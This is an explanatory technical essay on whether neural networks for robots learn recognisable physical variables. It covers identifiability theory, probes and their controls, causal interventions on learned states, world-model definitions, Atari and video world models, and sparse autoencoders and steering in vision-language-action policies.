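### Many descriptions of one motion

A set of variables can together encode a familiar quantity even if no single variable matches it. Suppose a pendulum has an angle of 0.2 and an angular velocity of 0.6, on scales chosen so that both vary by similar amounts. A network could store their sum, 0.8, and their difference, −0.4. Both original values can be recovered, because half the sum of the stored numbers is 0.2, the angle, and half their difference is 0.6, the velocity. But 0.8 alone is a poor guide to the angle, because an angle of 0.5 with a velocity of 0.3 gives the same sum.

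If angle and velocity are uncorrelated over many swings, the stored sum has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. An auditor who checks one variable at a time would therefore find only a loose match with either quantity. A regression that uses both stored variables would recover the angle perfectly. A network can also transform its variables nonlinearly, which makes the individual numbers even harder to recognise.

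Some translations that look complete lose information. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energies leave out information that its angle and angular velocity contain, although Zhang and colleagues say the energies could describe it equally well. In the equations that Chen and colleagues give, kinetic energy depends on the square of the velocity and potential energy on the cosine of the angle, so the two energies can be the same whether the pendulum is on the left or the right, and whether it is swinging up or down. They don't even determine whether it is about to speed up or slow down. Both quantities are familiar, but a robot that stored only these two would confuse situations that its controller has to treat differently.

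### What observation alone cannot settle

Statisticians treat the choice among descriptions as a question of *identifiability*, which is whether data and assumptions fix the hidden variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the strict definition. Let P_θ be the distribution of observations that a model produces with parameters θ. The model is identifiable if

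P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

so that two different settings never produce the same data. Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. The program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, exactly like a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No number of tosses can tell them apart, and a better algorithm wouldn't help, because identifiability belongs to the model and not to the method of estimation.

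Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden signals from their mixtures. It works when the mixing is linear, as when several microphones each record a weighted sum of the same voices, and the signals don't follow bell curves. A sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so the algorithm looks for the combinations of the recordings that are least like a bell curve.

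A camera mixes its causes nonlinearly, and in the nonlinear case the approach fails. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) restates Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 proof that, without additional structure, there are infinitely many solutions with no trivial relation to one another. For example, two independent quantities that follow the same bell curve form a round cloud when plotted against each other. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, as if stirring the cloud, leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. The new coordinates again follow two independent bell curves, but each one depends on both original quantities. A decoder that first undoes the stirring produces the same images as before.

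Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument to *disentanglement*, the aim that each learned number should follow a single factor in the world, such as an object's position. They proved that for any two or more independent factors z whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere. A learner that sees only the observations can't tell whether they were generated from z or from f(z), and a state that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

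The theorem covers independent factors and arbitrary worlds. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors, but they note that real data may have structure that a suitable design could exploit. They therefore tested existing designs by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. They trained each configuration 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. The method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

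No score computable without labels reliably identified the good runs. Settings chosen because they had worked on different images, by a different measure, did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 54.9% of trials, barely better than chance. Someone with labels for the true factors can find a well-disentangled model among the 50, but an auditor would use such a model hoping to avoid needing those labels.

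### What time and action add

Extra information about when or how each observation arose can rule out the tangled solutions. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) credits the first fully rigorous proof to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016, who assumed that the statistics of the hidden signals change from one stretch of time to the next. Suppose the first quantity in the stirred cloud varies twice as much as the second during some stretches. The cloud is then an oval, and stirring bends it into a shape whose coordinates are no longer independent, so the false solution can be recognized. A 2017 proof instead uses how each signal depends on its own past.

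Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, brought these cases under one scheme. Each observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time or the preceding history. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of observation and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled, which requires it to represent how the hidden signals vary with u. The signals must be independent of one another once u is known. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds that u must produce sufficiently diverse distributions, and lists the experimental condition as a possible u. Under these conditions, the method is guaranteed to recover the signals, but they may be reordered and each may be transformed separately. An angle could still come out as the third number, with its sign reversed and its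 scale stretched, so a person would have to recognise and name it.

A pendulum doesn't meet the independence requirement if u is the stretch of time, because within any one swing its speed depends on its angle and is highest at the bottom. This may be part of the reason Chen and colleagues got different variables at each restart, even though they trained on frames in chronological order.

A robot's actions can also help recover variables that people know. *Causal representation learning*, the search for hidden variables and the causal relations among them, often relies on interventions, which are deliberate changes to the world. Suppose a robot taps the earlier pendulum, which has an angle of 0.2 and a velocity of 0.6, and the velocity rises to 0.7 before the angle has time to change. The stored sum goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and the stored difference from −0.4 to −0.5, so both stored numbers change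 even though only the velocity did. A training rule that lets the tap change only one learned number therefore excludes the sum and difference.

But one kind of action isn't enough. Under that rule, the number that stays the same has to be a function of the angle alone, but the other number could still be the velocity plus the angle. To separate the velocity, the robot would also need a way to change the angle without changing the velocity. It would also have to be told, or assume, that each action changes only one thing, which is true of few real actions. A push can move a cup, turn it and make the liquid inside slosh, and if these effects always occur together, the pushes give the robot no reason to store them separately.

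A robot can also learn which of two variables is the cause by acting. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti show that if two variables follow bell curves and are linearly related, a model in which the first drives the second fits the data exactly as well as the reverse. A robot that only watches someone squeeze a sponge could therefore be unable to tell whether grip force causes compression or the other way around. If it varies the force itself, it can see the compression change in response.

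*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* compares learning from recorded data to receiving a laboratory notebook without being allowed into the laboratory. Chen and colleagues' networks learned this way. For each video of the swing stick, the researchers held the stick in a random position and applied a force, but the networks received only the images. The researchers also trimmed the double pendulum videos, partly to remove movement caused by people at the beginning and end, which made the recordings cleaner but discarded the moments when somebody intervened.

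### Variables designed to look familiar

Two follow-ups that first appeared in 2024 add assumptions about what a good variable looks like. Zhang and colleagues want variables that represent the system accurately, obey simple equations and change smoothly over time. Their network, TIDE, predicts its own next state, and training penalizes changes in the variables from frame to frame, changes in those changes, and so on up to the fourth order. TIDE rescales each variable before computing the penalty, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the variables towards zero.

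The resulting variables were much smoother than those from the original method, which often jumped between consecutive frames. TIDE trains for smoothness, so this doesn't show that it discovered anything. Mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable carries about another, is a better test because the training doesn't use the physical quantities. It rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for the single pendulum, but only from 1.35 to 1.39 for the double pendulum and from 2.05 to 2.08 for the elastic pendulum. Those last two differences are within the variation between training runs, so TIDE's variables seem to carry about as much information about the familiar quantities as the original method's did on these harder systems.

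They were far easier to write as formulas. With a program that searches for expressions made of sines, sums, differences and products, Zhang and colleagues fitted the first variable of the single pendulum as

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

where θ is the angle. The velocity doesn't appear, and for moderate swings z₀ falls steadily as θ rises, so it is tempting to label it "angle". But the formula gives about −0.35 both at θ = 0 and at θ = 190 degrees. If θ is 0 when the pendulum hangs straight down, as in Chen and colleagues' equations, z₀ has the same value for a hanging pendulum and for one that is almost upright. The second variable would have to tell them apart. With a formula, an auditor can find such a coincidence by calculation, which is a real advantage over a variable that nobody can write down.

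Some of the variables' familiarity comes from human choices. Zhang and colleagues fixed the order and weighting of the penalty at values that "yield meaningful state variables", and they gave the final network the true number of variables where it was known. They acknowledge that the resulting variables may not match human quantities perfectly, and they leave open under what conditions the variables would be identifiable. Smoothness alone isn't enough to identify them, because the sum and difference of a smooth angle and a smooth velocity are just as smooth as the originals. A familiar variable may also not be smooth, since an angle recorded between 0 and 360 degrees jumps at every full turn.

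Huang and colleagues also penalise jumps, and add a term that spreads the states out to prevent collapse. They use the smooth variables to learn an equation for how the state changes. They then use the equation to calculate where the system comes to rest and how fast it oscillates near that point. The estimated frequency was 5.157 for the single pendulum (true value 5.425) and 10.629 for a mass on a spring (true value 8.944). They regard such results as a starting point for further verification.

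These estimates don't require anyone to translate the variables. A pendulum takes the same time to swing whether we describe its state by its angle and velocity or by their sum and difference, so someone can check an estimated frequency with a stopwatch even if none of the variables has a name. Huang and colleagues also decode the resting state into an image, which shows the pendulum hanging straight down. An auditor who can't name a robot's variables could still check physical predictions like these, although such checks test the learned dynamics more than the categories.

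Assuming smoothness is safer for a pendulum than for a robot that handles objects. TIDE assumes that the state changes little between consecutive observations, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may fail where data collection is inefficient. With a gripper, it can fail even at a high frame rate, because a cup that slips or hits the table changes its motion almost instantly. A penalty on jumps pushes the network to smooth over that change.

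## Does finding a quantity in the learned state show that the robot uses it?

It does not, because the policy may ignore a quantity that a probe can read. The pendulum networks had no policy, so examining what their variables contained was enough. With a robot, an auditor also has to intervene on the learned state.

### Training and scoring a probe

The auditor freezes the encoder so that it can't adapt to the test. They then run the robot, usually in simulation, where the true position of every object is known. At each moment, they save the learned state s and the quantity of interest y. They then fit a function g, called a probe, that predicts y from s. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant, g(s) = w·s + b. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.

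The usual score is the explained variance, computed on data that the auditor kept out of the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Errors can be sizeable even when the score is high. An R² of 0.93 leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.07, or about 26%, of the quantity's standard deviation. If a block's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the probe is typically off by about 2.6 centimetres, which is a large error for a gripper.

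The auditor should hold out whole episodes rather than single frames. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so if a probe is trained on one frame, the next is almost no test of it. *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026), a study of world models for robot control, tested its probes on 1,800 frames from 300 new episodes and never split an episode between training and testing.

For yes-or-no quantities, researchers often report accuracy, which means little without a baseline. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used probes to test whether a model's memory held the layout of a maze's walls. A constant guess that used no memory scored 80.8% on the smaller mazes. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore make only about a fifth fewer errors than that guess.

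### What the probe can work out for itself

A powerful probe can compute a quantity that the robot never represented. If an encoder only copied the camera image, a large enough probe network could still learn to find the cup in that copy and score close to 1. That score would reflect the camera and the probe rather than the encoder. Linear probes are less prone to this, but when a state has thousands of numbers and the auditor has few examples, even a weighted sum can fit almost anything.

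Several controls help separate what the encoder learned from what the probe adds. The auditor can shuffle the targets, so that each state is paired with a position from some other moment. A probe should then score no better than a constant guess, and if it does better, the procedure is flawed. The auditor can also replace the encoder with an untrained copy with random weights, because anything a probe reads from that copy did not come from training. A third control is to train the same kind of probe directly on the observations.

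Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check for language models in 2019, called the control task. For a robot, the auditor might assign each object a fixed random number and train a probe to predict it. The robot's training did not involve these numbers, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which object has which number. A high score on the cup's position is convincing only if the same kind of probe does much worse on the control task.

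### A colour that no action depends on

Suppose a learned state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a ball and −1 for a cube, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The policy rolls the object if the first number is positive and grasps it otherwise. A linear probe for colour puts all its weight on the second number and scores an R² of 1. But reversing the sign of that number changes no action, while reversing the sign of the first changes every action. If red meant hot, the probe's score would reassure an auditor even though the robot would still grasp hot cubes.

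Interventions can also suggest that a policy uses a quantity when it doesn't. Suppose the colour number is noisy, with as much variance from noise as from colour, and nine in ten balls are red while nine in ten cubes are blue. Shape is then a good clue to colour. The best linear probe for colour has weights of about 0.59 on the shape number and 0.26 on the colour number, and its R² is 0.74. If the auditor shifts the state along this probe's direction, the shape number moves more than twice as far as the colour number. The action soon changes, which makes it look as though the policy uses colour. If shape and colour varied independently in the training data, the probe would ignore shape and the mistake would disappear.

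*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) reports a case in which trained agents' learned state kept information that their policy did not use. DreamerV3 agents learned four small grid-world tasks one after another while their world models kept training on stored experience from all of them. By the end, the policy had largely lost the ability to do one of the earlier tasks, with average scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs against a pass mark of 0.6. But the part of the world model that predicts reward from the learned state still distinguished successful moments in that task from unrewarded ones about as well as when the task was new.

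Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, on sequences generated by the model. In all three runs, the policy recovered the skill by imitating the best quarter of its attempts in these sequences, without acting in the real environment. So the learned state already contained enough information to perform the task when the policy was failing at it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same frozen model failed in all three runs, which suggests that the fault lay in how the policy learned from the model. These runs used simple grid worlds, and Nijjer makes no claim about larger settings.

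The learned states also drifted during training. Networks that trained alongside the encoder adapted to the drift, while frozen networks that read the same state got worse. A probe is also frozen once it has been fitted, so an auditor has to refit it whenever the encoder changes.

### When a network contains a model of the world

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turn these concerns into a definition. Their example is a hypothetical neural network that drives a robot vacuum cleaner. Let x be the real living room with the robot in it, h the camera and φ the first part of the network, so that the learned state is φ(h(x)). Let m(x) be the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. The learned state contains a world model if there is a function g for which

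g(φ(h(x))) = m(x)

for every situation x, at least approximately. In other words, reading the learned state gives the same place on the plan as looking at the room. The function g is a probe. Both g and m must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g, because otherwise almost any network would qualify. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so their world model describes only the current situation, whereas the world models elsewhere in robotics also predict the next one.

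Extra conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can get m from the observations. This condition is strict because, by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a short run of readings of a single quantity usually contains the full state of a system. For a pendulum, whose state has two variables, five successive readings are normally enough. A network that receives those five readings may appear to have learned the velocity when its input already contained it. The model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can get m from the network's output. For example, if engineers had trained the vacuum cleaner's network to report its position, finding the position inside the network would be unsurprising.

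The "causal" condition is the one that concerns use. Li and colleagues describe a state with two parts, where the first contains a world model and the rest of the network reads only the second. To exclude this, they require that the model determine some aspect of the output. If π is the policy and a picks out one aspect of its action, such as the direction in which the vacuum cleaner drives, there must be a function k for which

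k(g(s)) = a(π(s))

If this holds for the whole output, they call the model causally complete, which they expect only in small artificial tasks. They also recommend testing the equation on states that the encoder never produces. For example, if every ball were red and every cube blue, colour would predict the action perfectly in every recorded state. The auditor would have to construct the state of a red cube to discover that the policy ignores colour.

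Even a world model that passes these tests may explain only part of what a network does. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that probes could recover the board from its internal activity. Later investigations cited by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg found that the network also relied on various brittle heuristics. The 2025 definition also allows for local world models, which hold only in some situations, because many systems learn several tasks. A robot's policy might, for example, use an object's position on a tidy table but not on a cluttered one.

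### Probing two simulators of Atari games

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied probes and interventions to two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the codes for the next frame with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang trained linear and MLP probes on every layer of both models, using 10,000 frames of each game and the true object positions from the console's memory. The table gives the best R² for Breakout.

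| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle's position and the score from the pixels, so by the standard of Li and colleagues, neither model learned them. The ball is a better test, and its horizontal position is fairly easy to read from both models. The R² for its height is 0.58, however, which means a typical error of about two thirds of a standard deviation. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, linear probes for the ball reached an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

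Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear because the MLP probes did only slightly better than the linear ones. That fits IRIS well, but in one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball in Breakout and the MLP probe scored 0.91. An auditor who used only linear probes on that layer would have reported that the ball was missing from the representation.

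The controls show that training made the ball's position much easier for a linear probe to read, but not that the position was absent from the pixels or the untrained network. A linear probe can score about 0 by ignoring its input, so a score of −1.31 suggests that the probe fitted chance patterns in its training frames. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, more than the 8,000 frames available for training in each round. The untrained model scored about −1.2 on every quantity, even the game score, which is plainly visible on the screen.

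To test for use, Zhang shifted the activity h in a middle layer of IRIS along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + αŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and α is the size of the shift. The larger the shift, the more the predicted next codes changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representations. But a larger push in almost any direction is likely to disturb a network more, and Zhang reports no shifts in random directions for comparison. The measure also records how much the predictions changed without checking whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The difference between quantities is more informative. At the same shift size, the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball's did, so the direction clearly matters.

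IRIS also has 40 attention heads, the components that determine which codes each prediction draws on. Most heads attended mainly to a few positions in the image, and the four most selective attended to different regions. Zhang replaced each of the 16 codes in turn with zeros, an average or a random code. All three replacements gave nearly the same ranking of the codes by importance. The most important code covered the score and some of the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted codes. Replacement is better evidence of use than an attention map, because a head can attend to a region without affecting the prediction.

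For robotics, the study mainly demonstrates a method. It shows that a simple probe can read object positions from a network that was trained to predict images, not to report positions. But an Atari screen is flat and has few objects, while a robot arm has to deal with depth, hidden objects and contact forces. The console's memory also supplies exact values to check the probe against, but outside simulation someone has to measure them. Zhang's interventions changed only the world model's predictions, so it remains untested whether an agent trained with IRIS would move its paddle differently.

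### Quantities spread over many directions

A shift along one probe direction can test whether the robot uses a quantity only if the quantity lies mostly along that direction. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found a quantity that does not lie mostly along one direction in V-JEPA 2, a large video encoder that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden or future parts of a video. The encoder matters for robotics because *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that also takes a robot's actions as input. Given one frame and the movements of a real arm, that version predicted that a cup would move with the gripper if it was closed and stay in place if it was open.

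Joseph and colleagues studied only the encoder, using simulated videos of a rolling ball. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. To see how widely direction was spread across the state, the researchers trained a probe, removed the part of the state it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took roughly 40 to 50 rounds, and up to 80 near the output.

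They then tried to make the encoder represent a different direction of motion. Shifting the state along a single probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, when random angles would miss by 90 on average. Shifting it along all the probe directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. An auditor who shifted the state along only one probe's direction and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't use direction of motion. However, Joseph and colleagues measured success by decoding the angle again, which shows that the shifts controlled what probes could read, but not whether the predicted ball would have moved along the new path. Sparse autoencoders, which look for a different set of units inside a network, are one attempt to deal with quantities spread across many directions.

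The same encoder could also distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path. The probes for this task and for direction of motion relied on largely separate parts of the state, with only 7% to 13% of one lying within the other. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not reuse direction of motion to tell the videos apart, though people might expect it to. However, the small overlap between the probes can't exclude a nonlinear connection.

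Suppressing attention between nearby patches and frames, in the layers where direction first appears, lowered the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on the impossible videos from 78.3% to 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. This result is more convincing than a general loss of performance would have been, because the intervention spared an ability that doesn't depend on motion.

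Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, intervened on the network's parameters to find out how the agent stores and acts on memories. Sobotka found small subnetworks, or circuits, that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters, and used these circuits to edit the agent's behaviour with an average success rate of 90%. The successful edits are direct evidence that the circuits can control what the agent does.

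It is less clear that the original agent relied on those circuits alone. Sobotka found that removing everything outside such a circuit could improve agents that had not finished training. If choosing which parameters to keep can improve an agent, the search is partly training it, and might find a circuit that performs the task differently from the full network.

### Plots as a source of hypotheses

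Probes test only for quantities that somebody thought of, but plots can suggest others. The t-SNE method arranges the learned states on a page so that close neighbours stay together. In 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor made such maps for a network that played Atari games, then interpreted the clusters by looking at the game situations in them. More recent work on semantic clustering automates the grouping, but people still have to decide what each group has in common. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot can also be misleading, so the plot alone is weak evidence.

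In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) show how to follow up such a plot. They trained LeWorldModel, which predicts learned states without reconstructing images, on a simulated arm that moves a cube. In one version of the task, each episode had its own background picture. A t-SNE plot showed the states from each episode in a tight cluster, even though the arm and cube had moved. This suggested that the encoder was recording the background and, as a result, capturing less about the cube.

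The two versions of the task differed only in pixels showing things at least a metre from the camera, so any difference in results had to come from the background. When the background was varied instead of plain, the error of an MLP probe for the cube's position rose from 1.27 to 10.49 centimetres, and planning success fell from 74% to 52%. Even 52% may overstate how well the model plans, since Zu and colleagues found that random actions succeeded in 43.6% of trials on the plain version, although their evaluation differed somewhat.

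Some plots are made using the same labels they are meant to reveal. Zu and colleagues present one for a gear-assembly task, in which successful states form a separate region in their model and mix with failures in LeWorldModel. Most of their other plots use principal component analysis, which uses no information about the task, but they chose the projection for this one using the success labels. With enough numbers in the state, such a projection can separate almost any two sets of points. The contrast with LeWorldModel is still informative because both models' states were projected in the same way, but a score on held-out episodes would have been better evidence.

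### Better probe scores, better robots?

Robotics papers now routinely report probe scores next to success rates, so the two can be compared. Chen, Hou and colleagues added a training term that makes the model distinguish moments within the same episode by how things move. With varied backgrounds, this cut the probe's error for the cube from 10.49 to 5.10 centimetres, and planning success rose from 52% to 78%. With the plain background, it cut the error for the robot's own position from 2.74 to 0.61 centimetres, but success only rose from 74% to 76%, a difference of one trial out of 50. The learned state encoded the robot's position more precisely, but this apparently did little to improve planning.

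Zu and colleagues extended LeWorldModel by training it to predict several steps ahead, then also to recover the previous state and the action. The table shows that the R² of linear probes and the planning success on the cube task moved in opposite directions.

| | LeWorldModel | With several-step prediction | Σ-LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Block position on the table | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
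| Block relative to gripper | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Planning success | 66.5% | 71.0% | 82.6% |

The block's position can be recovered much less accurately from the several-step model's state than from LeWorldModel's, yet the several-step model plans no worse. Σ-LeWM plans best, although its score for the block's position is also below LeWorldModel's. It has the best score for the block's position relative to the gripper, which could plausibly matter more for picking the block up. But the full results cover six probed quantities, so at least one was likely to match the success rates by chance.

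The mismatch may also come from how these robots plan. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is closest to the state of the goal image, measuring distance as the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the state. Suppose that putting the block in the wrong place changes one number by 0.1, while an error in predicting the lighting changes another by 0.5. The block then adds 0.01 to the total and the lighting adds 0.25, so the planner may choose a plan that leaves the block in the wrong place. A linear probe can still recover the block's position exactly, because it can multiply the small number by a large weight.

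Neither paper reports scores for shuffled targets or an untrained encoder, and neither edits the learned state to test whether the robot uses a quantity found there. Such an edit would be fairly simple with this kind of planner. An auditor could change only the block's position in the goal state and see whether the arm moves the block to the new position.

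## What can be read inside large pretrained robot policies?

A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to connect pictures with text. They train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, then usually fine-tune it (train it further) on one robot and one set of tasks.

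These policies are pretrained on a lot of human language, so an auditor may find parts of the network that correspond to things people have names for. Other parts may not, because nobody specifies what features the network should form to control an arm, and an instruction names a whole task without describing the small movements that complete it. The policies also output actions rather than language. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, outputs each action as seven codes, each with 256 possible values. In π0.5, a 3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence, a vision-language backbone called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and a separate action expert outputs the next 50 actions as continuous numbers.

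Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* why robot policies are harder to inspect than language models. In a language model, researchers can name an internal feature by checking which words it makes more likely, or by reading the passages that activate it. A robot arm's movements have no comparable vocabulary. A small change in movement could also be noise, so researchers have to run the robot through a whole task to find out whether changing a feature matters.

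### Naming neurons with words

One approach uses the vocabulary that the model keeps from pretraining. In certain layers, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, scaled by how active the neuron is. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated that list as if it were the network's final output and looked up the words it would make most likely. One neuron in PaliGemma gave "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

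A neuron counted as having a recognisable pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words or word fragments had something in common. Such patterns were about as common in π0, an earlier robot model built on PaliGemma, as in PaliGemma itself. Robot training therefore seems to leave much of the vocabulary in place, but the criterion is lenient because up to 26 of the 30 entries may be unrelated to the pattern.

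To test the neurons' names, Häon and colleagues switched on groups of them at a fixed strength. In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA moved its gripper 27.7% farther on average with "fast" neurons switched on than with "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm, using a fine-tuned version of π0, the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and the "slow" neurons the slowest, while random neurons made little difference. But the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results close to those of the unmodified policy. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast. Those neurons may also have little to do with height or speed, despite the words associated with them. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified actions while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have output, so the test doesn't show how a steered arm would perform the task.

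Jin and colleagues later tried the method on π0.5 with a real arm, a pile of red chips and a pile of yellow ones. They instructed the arm to approach the chips while strengthening directions associated with words for one colour. Over ten trials per condition, strengthening these directions did not consistently move the arm towards that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

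### How a sparse autoencoder works

Häon and colleagues chose single neurons because reading them requires no extra training data. But a single neuron can take part in several unrelated features, each of which may also involve many other neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network meant to separate these features. It rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each will have a single meaning.

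Researchers first run the robot on many tasks and save the activity h at one layer, which in OpenVLA is a list of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder's encoder converts h into another list z, usually a longer one, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activity as

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction that this feature adds. In the classic version, training minimises

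L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose the network can rebuild the same activity either from two features with strengths 3 and 1 or from ten features with strength 1 each. The penalties are 4λ and 10λ, so training favors the two features. Training has to keep every direction dᵢ at length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

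The penalty also weakens features the reconstruction needs, so many recent versions drop it and keep only the k largest strengths, setting the rest to zero. Jin and colleagues gave their OpenVLA autoencoder 32,768 features and kept 64 active on average.

The next step is to find out what activates each feature. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared tasks that involve a concept, such as opening something, with tasks that do not. They scored each feature as

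score = d × f

where d is the difference in the feature's average strength between the two sets of tasks, divided by its standard deviation, and f is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 active ones. A feature that averages 3 in "open" tasks and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2, has d = 1. If it is active in 30% of samples, it scores 0.3. The researchers name the highest-scoring feature after the concept.

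The name is a hypothesis until an intervention tests it. To suppress or amplify feature i, researchers change the activity to

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢdᵢ

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 1.5 strengthens it by half. If a feature means "close the gripper", suppressing it should stop the gripper from closing without disturbing the reach towards the object. If the whole arm swings off course, the feature affects the robot's behavior but its name is probably wrong.

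### Instructions that are present but barely used

Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models and ACT, a policy without language input. The six models have between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. Over more than 420,000 trials on four simulated benchmarks, they changed the instructions, the models' internal activity or both. In one test, they left the instruction blank. The table gives success rates on two sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In the object set, the robot can largely infer the task from the picture, while in the goal set it faces the same scene with ten different goals.

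| Model | Object set, instruction | Object set, empty | Goal set, instruction | Goal set, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | not given | not given |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, hardly needs its instruction for tasks in the object set. Yet a linear probe identified the task from the model's activity with 97.7% to 100% accuracy. For π0.5, a probe identified the kind of prompt with 99.3% accuracy.

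The probe scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. Grant and colleagues state that prompt classification accuracy exceeds 99% for every model with language input, but their detailed results list this accuracy only for π0.5. A task probe's accuracy may also come partly from information in the images. And a probe can distinguish an empty prompt from a full sentence without using the sentence's meaning.

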